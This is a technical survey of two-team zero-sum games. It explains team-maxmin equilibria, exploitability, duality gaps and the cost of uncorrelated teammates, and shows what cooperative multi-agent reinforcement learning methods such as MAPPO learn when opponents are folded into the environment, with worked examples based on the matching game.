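# Cooperative reinforcement learning for team-maxmin equilibria: treating the opposing team as part of the environment

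## What are two-team zero-sum games, and what is cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning?

In a two-team zero-sum game, two groups of players compete, all members of a group receive the same reward, and one group's gain is exactly the other's loss. Contract bridge is the usual example, because two partners share a score and every point they win counts as a loss for the other pair. If one side has only one player, game theorists call it an adversarial team game.

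In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents (programs or machines that choose actions) learn through trial and error to maximise a reward they all share. These methods can be applied to a two-team zero-sum game when the opposing team plays by fixed rules, because the first team can then treat its opponents as part of the environment and face a purely cooperative problem. Solving that problem may not lead to good play against an opponent who can change. Game theory has a standard for such play, the team-maxmin equilibrium, in which teammates who randomise separately get the best result they can against the opponent who hurts them most.

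*Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) gives bridge and football as typical two-team games. In *Fictitious Cross-Play*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained teams for full eleven-a-side matches in a football simulator. *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2024) lists robotics among the fields where teams compete, and *Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) models a team of pursuers chasing one evader.

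### The game models

In a normal-form game, all players act once, at the same time. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines such a game by a finite set of agents, a finite set of actions for each agent, and a reward function for each agent that assigns a number to every joint action, which is a combination of one action per agent. Two teams need only a single function, u. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) puts n players on one team and m on the other; each of the n players receives u, and each of the m players receives −u. The game is therefore zero-sum between the teams, but if three players face two, their five individual payoffs need not add up to zero.

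The matching game is a very small adversarial team game that is useful for trying out ideas. Two teammates and one opponent each pick 0 or 1 without seeing the others' choices. The team earns 1 if the teammates pick the same number and the opponent picks the other one. Otherwise, it earns 0.

| Teammates' choices | Opponent picks 0 | Opponent picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both pick 1 | 1 | 0 |
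| They differ | 0 | 0 |

Most contests last longer than one move, and the standard model for them is the Markov game, or stochastic game. Littman proposed it as a basis for learning among several agents in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994). The game has a set of states, each describing a situation such as the positions of all players and the ball. At each step the players observe the current state s and choose their actions at the same time. The team's joint action a and the opposing side's action b yield a reward r(s, a, b) for the team and −r(s, a, b) for the other side. The state and the actions also determine the probabilities of the next state. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) sets out this model in full for a team that faces one adversary.

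A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t. Littman's test case was a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid with γ = 0.9, so a goal ten steps away was worth about 0.35 times as much as an immediate one. Equivalently, γ is the probability that the game continues after each step.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Where a player has only a partial view, the rule works from that player's own history of observations instead. Write x for the policy of the team under study and y for the policy of the opposing side. The value V(x, y) is the team's expected discounted reward when the two meet:

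V(x, y) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

In a normal-form game only the first term exists. For the matching game, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two teammates pick 1, and q the probability that the opponent does. If all three randomise separately, then

V(x, y) = p₁p₂(1 − q) + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)q.

The products p₁p₂ and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) appear because this team uses an independent policy, in which each teammate randomises separately. A correlated policy is a probability distribution over the team's joint plans, and it requires a random signal that all teammates see before play. For example, two teammates who each toss their own fair coin will get different results half the time, but if they both follow the same coin, their choices will always match.

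### Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

A best response is a policy that earns a player the most when everybody else's policy stays fixed. A team best response is a joint policy that earns a team the most when the opposing team's policy stays fixed. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. A team Nash equilibrium requires each team's joint policy to be a team best response, so no team can gain even if all its members change their policies together.

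Every team Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not team Nash equilibria. In a coordination game from the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues, two teammates earn 10 if both choose A or both choose B, and nothing if they differ. We can add an opponent who has only one available action and so cannot affect the result. If each teammate chooses by tossing a fair coin, they match half the time and earn 5 on average. A teammate who switches alone to A still earns 5 on average, so the pair of coin tosses is a Nash equilibrium. It is not a team Nash equilibrium, because the teammates would earn 10 if both switched to A. Xu and colleagues call team Nash equilibria "global" and ordinary Nash equilibria "local".

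Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, even when all players randomise separately, but a team Nash equilibrium may not exist when teammates use independent policies. One always exists if both teams can use correlated policies, because each team can then be treated as one player in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from a team Nash equilibrium. It adds up what the two teams would gain if each switched to a team best response:

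exploitability(x, y) = [max over x′ of V(x′, y) − V(x, y)] + [V(x, y) − min over y′ of V(x, y′)]

The two middle terms cancel, leaving the most that any team policy earns against y minus the least that x earns against any opponent, which is the worst-case value of x. Neither bracket can be negative, so the sum is zero exactly when neither team can improve. In the coordination game, the two coin tosses have an exploitability of 5, all of it from what the team could gain by changing its policy.

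The same idea has several names. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses the duality gap of a two-player game, and Donmez and colleagues define a team-Nash gap as the sum of every team's gain from a joint deviation. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) uses NashConv, the sum of the gains open to individual players. These measures agree when each team has one player. When teams have more than one player, the sum over individual players can be zero even though a team could still gain a lot by deviating jointly, as the coin tosses show.

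### Why a team is not one large player

If every player sees the full state and something coordinates each team's moves, we can treat each team as a single player and apply the well-developed theory of two-player games. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* (2026) takes this approach to a game between a red team and a blue team on a network. Each team has one policy, which assigns probabilities to the team's joint actions based on the full joint state.

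Bridge meets neither condition. Each partner holds cards that the other cannot see, so neither has all the team's information. McAleer and colleagues study a setting in which teammates can agree on a joint plan beforehand but cannot communicate once play begins. Anagnostides and colleagues note more generally that communication within a group is often difficult or impossible.

Even when information is not an obstacle, a single controller for the whole team faces a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with team size. If a team has n members with k actions each, the controller must choose among kⁿ joint actions. Eleven footballers with ten actions each have a hundred billion joint actions, but only 110 individual actions in total. Kalogiannis and colleagues design their algorithm so that its running time depends on the sum of the players' action counts, not their product. *Computing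 Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) reports the same exponential growth for jointly coordinated strategies, which limits methods that search for the best correlated policy.

### Learning by reward

A reinforcement learner usually starts without knowing the reward function or the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It acts, records what happens and adjusts its policy. A single learner in a fixed environment is modeled as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one player.

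Value learning estimates how good each action is and then picks the best. Q(s, a) is the estimated discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the learner takes action a, receives reward r, arrives in state s′, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′). The estimates converge to the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and averages in new information slowly enough. The resulting policy is deterministic, which can be a serious weakness against an opponent. In Littman's soccer game, a Q-learning policy trained against a random opponent won 99.4% of its games against that opponent, but won none after Littman froze it and trained a challenger against it. Minimax-Q, a variant that assumes the opponent will choose the reply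 that is worst for the learner, produced randomised policies. The one trained against a copy of the same learner won 37.5% of its games against its own challenger, compared with the 50% expected in an even contest. Freezing a policy and training an opponent to beat it remains a practical way to estimate exploitability in games too large for exact calculation, though an opponent that learns badly makes the policy look less exploitable than it is.

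Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. The policy is typically a neural network with adjustable parameters, and the learner changes them in the direction that raises expected reward. Albrecht and colleagues give that direction as the average, over the states and actions that the current policy produces, of

Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. In plain terms, the learner plays, looks at the reward that followed each action, and makes the more rewarding actions more likely. Raw rewards vary a great deal from one episode to the next, so most current methods train a second network, the critic, to predict the reward still to come; the policy network is then the actor. Suppose the critic predicts 3 from the present state, the action brings a reward of 1, and the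 critic predicts 4 from the next state. With γ = 0.9 the result is 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 1.6 better than predicted, and the learner raises the probability of that action. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, also limits how far one update can move the policy, because a large step can ruin a policy that was working.

### Central training, separate play

A team can use these methods in two obvious ways. One central learner can choose all the actions, but this runs into the obstacles of size and communication. Alternatively, each teammate can learn alone and treat the others as part of the environment. This scales well, but the environment keeps changing as the teammates learn, which can make training unstable.

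Centralised training with decentralised execution lies between the two. During training, typically in a simulator, the critic receives the full state or the observations of all teammates, while each actor receives only its own agent's observations. After training, the critic is no longer needed, and the actors can play without exchanging information. In their textbook, Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a game in which a "speaker" knows which landmark is the goal but cannot move, while a "listener" can move but does not know the goal. Learners with a central critic reached higher rewards than learners whose critics had only local information. However, a central critic does not always help. Albrecht and colleagues also report that the extra inputs can make policy updates noisier and, in theory, bring no stronger guarantee of convergence.

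MAPPO, short for multi-agent PPO, applies this scheme to PPO. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) gave the critic global information and had interchangeable teammates share one actor network and one critic network. MAPPO beat the value-based method QMIX by a wide margin on short football scenarios against scripted opponents, succeeding in 88% of attempts in one scenario, compared with 8% for QMIX. The central critic's contribution depends on the task. In StarCraft battles, a version with purely local critics did about as well, but in five-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the central critic raised the average score from 20.75 to 23.04. Newer methods still build on MAPPO. For example, Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras (2025), in *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions and Online Opponent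 Modeling*, extended it to zero-sum games between very large teams.

A shared critic improves the estimate of expected return, but the teammates remain separate decision-makers. Each agent's update changes only its own action probabilities, given how everyone else currently behaves. Xu and colleagues class MAPPO as decentralised learning despite its central critic, because each agent optimises its own return and treats both teammates and opponents as part of the environment.

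## Which objective does a team-maxmin equilibrium maximise?

A policy gradient method such as MAPPO raises V(x, y) for the particular opposing policy y that is present during training. A team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) maximises a different function, the worst-case value of the team's policy:

φ(x) = min over y of V(x, y).

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) introduced the equilibrium for normal-form games between a team and one opponent. It consists of an independent team policy x* that maximises φ and an opponent strategy y* that makes the pair (x*, y*) a Nash equilibrium. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) states the assumption that teammates can talk before play but not during it. They therefore choose their policies together, and then each draws an action alone.

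The minimum in φ ranges over infinitely many randomised policies, but checking a finite list is enough. Let a joint plan b name one action for every opponent. If the opposing side plays plan b with probability y(b), the team earns

V(x, y) = Σ y(b) V(x, b), summed over all plans b.

This is an average of what the team earns against the separate plans, and an average is never lower than its lowest entry. Some single plan therefore hurts the team at least as much as any mixture does, so φ(x) is the smallest V(x, b). In a Markov game whose opponents see the full state, the same holds against a team policy that depends only on the state, because the opponents then face a Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimal policy.

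φ is therefore the same function whether or not the opponents can correlate, because one fixed plan already reaches the minimum and needs no shared signal. Schulman and Vazirani (2019) rely on this in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* when they let the side that moves second reply deterministically. The team under study has to commit to x before the opponents reply, so it usually needs to randomise, and whether its members can randomise together makes a large difference.

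### The matching game solved

In the matching game, the team earns p₁p₂ on average if the opponent always picks 0, and (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) if the opponent always picks 1, where p₁ and p₂ are again the teammates' probabilities of picking 1. Hence

φ(x) = min{ p₁p₂, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) }.

The product of the two entries is p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂). Each factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is at most 1/4, and equals 1/4 only when pᵢ = 1/2. The product is therefore at most 1/16, so the smaller entry is at most 1/4. Two separate fair coins achieve 1/4, and no other independent policy does.

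| Team policy | Earns if opponent picks 0 | Earns if opponent picks 1 | Worst-case value φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always pick 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each picks 1 with probability 3/4, separately | 9/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Each tosses a separate fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both follow one shared fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The shared coin doubles the team's guarantee because the teammates never lose a round by choosing different numbers. No correlated policy can guarantee more than 1/2, since an opponent who tosses a fair coin will pick the teammates' number half the time. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, solves the same game with the opponent's labels swapped, so the team wins when all three pennies match, and also finds a guarantee of 1/4 for independent teammates.

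The game has exactly three Nash equilibria. Raising p₁ changes V at the rate p₂ − q, where q is the opponent's probability of picking 1. The first teammate therefore prefers 1 when the second picks 1 more often than the opponent does, and 0 when the second picks it less often. The second teammate's preference depends on p₁ in the same way. Raising q changes V at the rate 1 − p₁ − p₂, so the opponent prefers 1 when p₁ + p₂ is above 1.

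- If p₁ + p₂ = 1, the opponent is indifferent, and both teammates are content only at p₁ = p₂ = q = 1/2. The team earns 1/4.
- If p₁ + p₂ > 1, the opponent picks 1 for certain. Each teammate then stays with 1 only if the other also picks 1 for certain, so all three choose 1 and the team earns 0.
- If p₁ + p₂ < 1, the mirror image of that argument leads all three to choose 0, and the team again earns 0.

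When all three players choose 1, the team earns 0 every round, and neither teammate can improve on this alone, because switching to 0 only breaks their match. If both switched, they would earn 1. In *Team–maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) use this game, again with swapped labels, to show that the worst Nash equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for the team than the TME, even with three players, two actions each and payoffs of only 0 and 1. The team's value here is 1/4 at the TME and 0 at the worst Nash equilibrium, so the ratio between them is unbounded.

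The TME in this game is not a team Nash equilibrium. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, teammates who both switched to 1 would earn 1/2 instead of 1/4. The TME therefore has an exploitability of 1/4, so using exploitability to measure a team's training would give a positive number even after the team had found the best independent policy.

### Why it is the team's best Nash equilibrium

Von Stengel and Koller proved that, against one opponent, the TMEs are exactly the Nash equilibria with the highest team payoff. Half of the proof is to show that no Nash equilibrium gives the team more than φ(x*). In any Nash equilibrium (x, y), the opponent's strategy y is a best response to x, so the team's payoff is φ(x). This is at most φ(x*), because x* maximises φ.

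It remains to show that x* is part of a Nash equilibrium. Pairing it with an arbitrary best response by the opponent may not give one. In the matching game, when both teammates flip fair coins, always picking 0 is a best response for the opponent, but each teammate would then want to switch to 1. The opponent therefore needs a best response that also gives no teammate a reason to deviate. Von Stengel and Koller found one using duality in linear programming, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. The argument below follows the later version in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023), with signs reversed because the team in that paper minimises.

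Let the team have k members and write v for φ(x*). Consider an auxiliary game between a controller and the opponent. The controller proposes a new policy xᵢ for every teammate i. A lottery then selects one teammate, who switches to the proposed policy while all the others keep theirs from x*. The opponent chooses y without seeing the lottery's result. On average the team earns

W(x, y) = (1/k) Σ V(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ, y), summed over the teammates i,

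where x*₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everybody on the team except i. Only one teammate moves at a time, so the new policies never multiply each other. W is therefore linear in the proposal and linear in y, which makes the auxiliary game an ordinary two-player zero-sum game with a well-defined value.

**The value of the auxiliary game is v.** The controller can guarantee v by proposing x* itself. Suppose some other proposal x̂ guaranteed more, say v + δ. Then let every teammate in the original game use the policy from x̂ with a small probability ε and the policy from x* otherwise, each deciding separately. The chance that two or more of them use x̂ at once is of order ε², so against any opponent action b the team earns

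(1 − kε) V(x*, b) + kε W(x̂, b) + terms of order ε².

The first two terms add up to at least v + kεδ. For a small enough ε, the gain kεδ outweighs the ε² terms whatever b is, so the shifted policy has a worst-case value above v. But the shifted policy is still independent, which contradicts the assumption that x* is the best independent policy, so no such x̂ can exist.

Because the auxiliary game has value v, duality gives the opponent a strategy y* such that W(x, y*) ≤ v for every proposal x. If the controller proposes x*, this gives V(x*, y*) ≤ v. The team earns at least φ(x*) = v when it plays x*, so V(x*, y*) = v and y* is a best response to x*. Now take a proposal that changes only teammate i's strategy. The other k − 1 terms in the sum that defines W all equal v, so the remaining term, V(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ, y*), cannot exceed v. No teammate therefore gains by deviating alone, and (x*, y*) is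 a Nash equilibrium.

A small linear program gives the opponent's strategy. For a candidate y, let zᵢ be the most that teammate i could earn against y while the other teammates keep to x*. The program finds the y that minimises z₁ + … + z_k. In the matching game, z₁ and z₂ both equal half of the larger of q and 1 − q, so their sum is smallest at q = 1/2, the opponent's strategy in the equilibrium found above.

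Completing the equilibrium is therefore easy once x* is known, but finding x* is NP-hard in general. The proof, however, requires only that no small step away from x* improves φ to first order. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues used this to build Nash equilibria from stationary points, and Kalogiannis and colleagues extended the method to Markov games.

### Several opponents who randomise independently

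Both halves of the proof depend on having a single opponent. Several opponents who can correlate their actions act as one player whose actions are joint plans, so the proof still holds. If they must randomise independently, both halves can fail.

For example, in a variant of the matching game with the roles reversed, the side under study is a lone player facing two opponents. The lone player loses 2 if it chooses 0 and both opponents choose 1, loses 1 if it chooses 1 and both opponents choose 0, and otherwise loses nothing. If it chooses 1 with probability r, its expected loss is 2(1 − r) when both opponents choose 1 and r when both choose 0. The worst-case value φ is highest when these two losses are equal, at r = 2/3, which gives φ = −2/3.

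If all three players choose 1, the lone player loses nothing and neither opponent can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium with payoff 0. That payoff is far above the maximum of φ, although always choosing 1 has a worst-case value of only −1. The first half of the proof fails because each opponent is playing a best response individually but the pair is not, since they could win 1 by switching to 0 together.

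The policy r = 2/3 also belongs to no Nash equilibrium. Against it, the opponents earn the same from matching on 0 as from matching on 1, so neither gains by deviating alone in three cases: both choose 0, both choose 1, or each tosses a separate fair coin. If both choose 0, the lone player would rather choose 0, and if both choose 1, it would rather choose 1. If they toss coins, the lone player's expected loss is 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 from choosing 0 and 1/4 from choosing 1, so it would again rather choose 1. Opponents with a shared signal can support r = 2/3 by both choosing 1 with probability 1/3 and both choosing 0 with probability 2/3. This strategy is a distribution over joint plans, which is what linear-programming duality supplies, and independent opponents cannot play it.

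*Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* (Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, 2026) identifies a class of games without this difficulty. In one example, rangers guard a nature reserve against several poachers, and each poacher's success depends on the rangers and on that poacher's own choice, but not on the other poachers. The team's total loss is then a sum with one term per opponent, and its expected value depends only on how often each opponent takes each action. The opponents can therefore replace a correlated strategy with independent ones that keep those frequencies, without changing any payoff. In such games, independent opponents can support the maximiser of φ.

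### Existence

In a finite game, φ is the smallest of finitely many continuous functions, and the independent policies form a closed and bounded set, so φ has a maximum. With one opponent, the duality argument extends any policies that attain this maximum to an equilibrium. This existence proof does not use Nash's theorem or any other fixed-point theorem, which Iimura singles out as interesting in its own right.

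Iimura extended the result to games with infinitely many actions, such as firms choosing prices from a continuous range. The theorem requires convex and compact strategy sets and a bounded payoff that is concave in each teammate's strategy taken separately and convex in the opponent's strategy. The payoff may jump, but only in directions that still allow the maximum and the minimum to exist. Under these conditions, even if players do not randomise, a team-maxmin profile exists and every such profile is part of an equilibrium. If players may randomise, the convexity and concavity conditions are unnecessary. The proof follows the one for finite games but replaces linear programming with Sion's minimax theorem, which covers infinite strategy sets.

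If all teammates but one are fixed at x*, the remaining teammate faces the opponent in a two-player game. All k such games have the same value. The opponent needs one strategy that is optimal in all of them, and Iimura's theorem guarantees that one exists. He leaves open whether this remains true under the weaker condition of quasiconcavity. The proof adds up the payoffs of the k games, and a sum of quasiconcave functions need not be quasiconcave.

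### Why φ is not concave

Iimura's theorem requires concavity in each teammate's strategy separately, because requiring concavity in all of them together would rule out most team games. A function is concave if its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Any local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so a method that increases the function in small steps cannot get stuck at a lower one.

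If both teammates in the matching game pick 1 with the same probability t, where t is at most 1/2, then φ = t². The value is 0 at t = 0 and 1/4 at t = 1/2. At t = 1/4 it is 1/16, which is below 1/8, the average of those two values. This happens because of the product p₁p₂. V is linear in each teammate's probabilities when the others' are fixed, but when two teammates change theirs together, the changes multiply. The slope of φ is zero at t = 0, so teammates who both always pick 0 gain nothing to first order from any small change, even though their worst-case value is the lowest possible.

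With a shared signal, the team chooses the probabilities of whole joint plans directly. V is linear in those probabilities, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave, so a linear program finds the best correlated policy. This does not work for independent policies because mixing two of them can produce a policy that is not independent. For example, an equal mix of "both pick 0" and "both pick 1" is the shared coin, which two separate coins cannot reproduce. In their 2026 paper on team zero-sum games, Anagnostides and colleagues identify this loss of concavity as the main obstacle once a team has more than one member.

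Basilico and colleagues give a variant whose solution is irrational. In terms of the matching game, a win with two 0s pays 2 and a win with two 1s pays 1. Each teammate's best probability of picking 1 is then 2 − √2, about 0.586, and the guaranteed value is 6 − 4√2, about 0.343. A linear program with whole-number payoffs always has a solution in fractions, so no single linear program written directly in those payoffs can produce these values. With a shared signal, the guaranteed value is a fraction, 2/3.

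### Committing first and committing second

In the definition of φ, the team commits to its policy and the opponent replies. Reverse the order in the matching game, so that the opponent first commits to picking 1 with probability q. The teammates can then both pick 1 and earn 1 − q, or both pick 0 and earn q. The opponent's best choice is q = 1/2, and the team earns 1/2. In symbols,

max over x of min over y of V(x, y) = 1/4, but min over y of max over x of V(x, y) = 1/2.

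The difference between the two values is the duality gap. In a two-player zero-sum game it is always zero, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. In a team game, the side that commits second can reply with a fixed joint plan, which needs no randomness, so it loses nothing when its members can't correlate. The whole loss falls on the side that commits first. For this reason, Farina suggests some caution with the word "equilibrium" in TME.

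A team Nash equilibrium in independent policies exists exactly when the gap is zero. In such an equilibrium, x and y are team best responses to each other, so the team's payoff equals both φ(x) and the most that any team policy could earn against y. This is possible only if the two orders of commitment give the same value. When they do, the policies that are best for each side when it commits first form a team Nash equilibrium. The matching game has a gap of 1/4, so it has no such equilibrium.

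### How much a team loses without correlation

Basilico and colleagues divide the team's worst-case value under the best correlated policy by its worst-case value under the TME. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and a single opponent, this ratio is at most m^(k−1) for k teammates with m actions each, and some games reach that bound. The matching game reaches its bound of 2. For three teammates with ten actions each, the bound is 100.

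Their worst case generalises the matching game: the team earns 1 if all players, including the opponent, choose the same action, and 0 otherwise. With a shared signal, the teammates all play the same randomly chosen action, which matches the opponent's with probability 1/m, where m is the number of actions. Without a signal, the k teammates choose independently, and all of them match the opponent with probability 1/m^k. Each teammate after the first multiplies the loss by m, so the bound grows exponentially with the size of the team but only polynomially with the number of actions.

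Basilico and colleagues prove that the loss is never greater by converting any correlated policy into an independent one. The first teammate plays each action as often as under the correlated policy. Each of the others chooses uniformly at random among the actions that the correlated policy ever gives them. Every joint plan then keeps at least 1/m^(k−1) of its original probability, and since no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least that fraction of its guaranteed value.

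Schulman and Vazirani show that the result can be arbitrarily bad if all the teammates keep their individual frequencies. Suppose two teammates win only if both choose 1, and a shared signal has them do so 1% of the time. If each separately chooses 1 with probability 1%, they win only 0.01% of the time, and the proportional loss grows as the winning plan becomes rarer. With the conversion by Basilico and colleagues, the second teammate chooses 1 half the time, and the pair wins 0.5% of the time.

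Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case. Basilico and colleagues generated games with random payoffs for three to five players, with 100 games for each combination of player and action numbers, and found average ratios close to 1. With three players, the average settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. These figures may even overstate the loss, because the solver could not always find the exact TME and the ratio was calculated from the best policy it found. But random payoffs are a lenient test, because they seldom make success depend on exact agreement between teammates, as a pass in football or a convention in bridge does. In a structured class of price-competition games, the loss grew with the number of actions.

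Schulman and Vazirani measure the loss as a difference and allow several players on both sides. Their payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If v is the value of the game when both teams can correlate, a team of k players with m actions each loses at most

(1 + v)(1 − m^(1−k))

by randomising independently. This is the bound of Basilico and colleagues in other units: 1 + v is the correlated value measured from the lowest possible payoff, and the team is sure to keep a fraction 1/m^(k−1) of it.

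The opposing team's loss follows the same formula with 1 − v in place of 1 + v, and the duality gap is the sum of the two losses. For two teams of equal size, the gap is therefore at most 2(1 − m^(1−k)), where 2 is the largest difference the payoffs allow. With two actions per player, some games reach this bound, so the largest gap is 0 for single players, 1 for teams of two, 1.5 for teams of three and 1.875 for teams of five. For more than two actions, Schulman and Vazirani prove that the largest gap approaches 2 at nearly the same exponential rate as the teams grow.

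In their two-action example, each player chooses one of two numbers. If all members of one team choose the same number and the other team's members do not, the first of these teams wins. If both teams are united, the numbers decide the winner as in matching pennies, and if neither is, the game is a tie. The team that commits first has to be unpredictable, which pushes its k members towards choosing each number with equal probability, but players who randomise independently rarely all choose the same number. The second team sees the probabilities and can unite on whichever number is less likely to lose, which is beaten by only one of the first team's joint plans. With five players on each team, the second team earns at least 15/16 on average, out of a maximum of 1.

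A team can be at a disadvantage in this contest even if only some of its players commit first. Schulman and Vazirani also let individual players from the two teams commit in any order. If the first two players to commit are on the same team, the other team can secure an average of at least 1/2, however many players have yet to choose. In another of their games, swapping two neighbours in the order changes the value by an amount proportional to 1/k, so the disadvantage of going first builds up gradually over the whole team.

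## What does a team learn when the opposing team is treated as part of the environment?

The worst-case value φ is defined for an opponent that always finds the most damaging reply, but few training runs include one. More often, the opposing team is a script or a frozen network, and a cooperative method such as MAPPO or QMIX trains the team against it.

### Folding the opponents into the game

Suppose the opponents follow a fixed policy y, which gives the probability y(b | s) of each of their joint actions b in state s. They act at the same time as the team, so b may depend on s but not on the team's current joint action a. Averaging over b gives a new reward function and a new transition rule:

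r_y(s, a) = Σ y(b | s) r(s, a, b)

P_y(s′ | s, a) = Σ y(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b), both summed over b.

Together, r_y and P_y define a Markov game in which only the team acts and all players share one reward. At every step, a team policy x has the same probability of reaching each state and taking each joint action there as it has against y in the original game, and it earns the same average reward. Its expected return is therefore V(x, y) in both games, so a policy that maximises the expected return in the cooperative game is a team best response to y. The learner doesn't need to compute the averages r_y and P_y, because the rewards and next states it records while playing against y are samples from them.

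In the matching game, if the opponent picks 1 with probability q, the teammates face a pure coordination game. Their expected reward is q if they match on 0 and 1 − q if they match on 1.

If every teammate sees the full state, the cooperative game is a Markov decision process with joint actions, which has a deterministic optimal policy. Each teammate can follow its own part of that policy without a shared signal. If teammates see only part of the state, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), the standard setting for cooperative learning methods. *Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (Leroy, Pisane and Ernst, 2022) derives a Dec-POMDP from a two-team game by holding one team's policy constant.

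A deterministic optimum still exists in a Dec-POMDP whose episodes have a fixed finite length. If the policies of the opponents and all but one teammate are fixed, the expected return of the remaining teammate's randomised policy is an average of the expected returns of its deterministic policies, so the best of those does at least as well. Replacing the teammates' policies one at a time in this way produces a deterministic joint policy that does at least as well as the original. Finding the best one is harder because the number of candidates grows doubly exponentially with the length of the episode (Leroy, 2024, *Contributions to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

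### Opponents with a memory

The derivation requires y to be stationary, meaning that the opponents respond to the same situation with the same probabilities throughout training. It also assumes that their actions depend only on the state s, which is often false. In StarCraft II, for example, the built-in rule for a combat unit selects a target by a priority score. Leroy and colleagues explain that the unit keeps this target until the target's priority drops or the unit can no longer attack it. The unit can therefore attack different targets in two situations that look identical on the map.

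The reduction still works if the state includes the opponents' memory m, because their next action depends on m and the pair (s, m) changes according to a fixed rule. But the team cannot see m, so even a game with a fully visible map becomes partially observable.

Suppose the matching game is played for many rounds against an opponent who starts at random and then alternates between 0 and 1. The opponent picks each number half the time, so teammates who ignore the past can win at most half the rounds on average. Teammates who remember the last round can win every round after the first. For example, if they both picked 1 and won, the opponent must have picked 0 and will pick 1 next, so they should both pick 0. Teammates who reduced the opponent's behaviour to an average of q = 1/2 would miss this pattern.

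### Four kinds of opponent

With one fixed opponent, the team maximises V(x, y) for a single y, regardless of how it performs against other opponents. This is harmless if the same joint policy is best against every relevant opponent. Xu and colleagues construct such a game, in which a team's best response is for everyone to choose 0, whether the opponents all choose 0 or all choose 1. This policy is also the team Nash equilibrium. They prove that, for a broad class of learning rules, a team reaches this equilibrium from more starting points when its opponents are fixed at either policy than in self-play, where it trains against a copy of itself.

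The opponent's policy may instead be drawn from a mixture at the start of each episode and stay fixed until it ends. If policy y_k has probability μ_k, the team maximises the average Σ μ_k V(x, y_k). The problem is still fully cooperative, with the opponent's identity as a hidden part of the state. In a one-round game, the mixture is equivalent to a single opponent playing the average policy. In a longer game, the team can work out which policy it faces. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the opponent in the matching game will pick 0 in every round or 1 in every round. The teammates both pick 1 in the first round, see whether they won, and win every round after that. With γ = 0.9, their expected return is 1/2 + 9 = 9.5, compared with 5 against an opponent who tosses a new coin each round.

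Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, study this problem for a single learner with one opponent. The learner keeps a belief, a probability for each possible opponent policy. It first learns Q-values against each policy separately, then rates each action by the average of those Q-values, weighted by the belief. This average is exact if an episode contains only one decision, but approximate in longer episodes because it leaves out what the learner will discover about the opponent later. In a team, teammates who see different parts of the game may also form different beliefs and so prepare for different opponent policies.

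*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows the difficulty in a StarCraft II experiment where ten marines fought eleven. One script made the enemy shoot the nearest marine, and another made it shoot the weakest. A wounded marine should retreat from the first kind of enemy, but against the second it should step forward and draw fire while the others shoot. QMIX and MAPPO learned to win all or nearly all battles against either script within two million steps, but they won only 37% and 39% when one of the two scripts was chosen at random. Some of this loss may be unavoidable because the team needs time to identify the script, but slow learning could also explain much of it.

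Against an opponent who always best-responds, the team's objective becomes φ(x), which a TME maximises. The environment is then no longer fixed, because r_y and P_y change whenever the team changes its policy. The opponent must also respond to the team's probabilities rather than the actions drawn from them. In the matching game, an opponent who saw the teammates' numbers before choosing could copy them every time and hold the team to 0.

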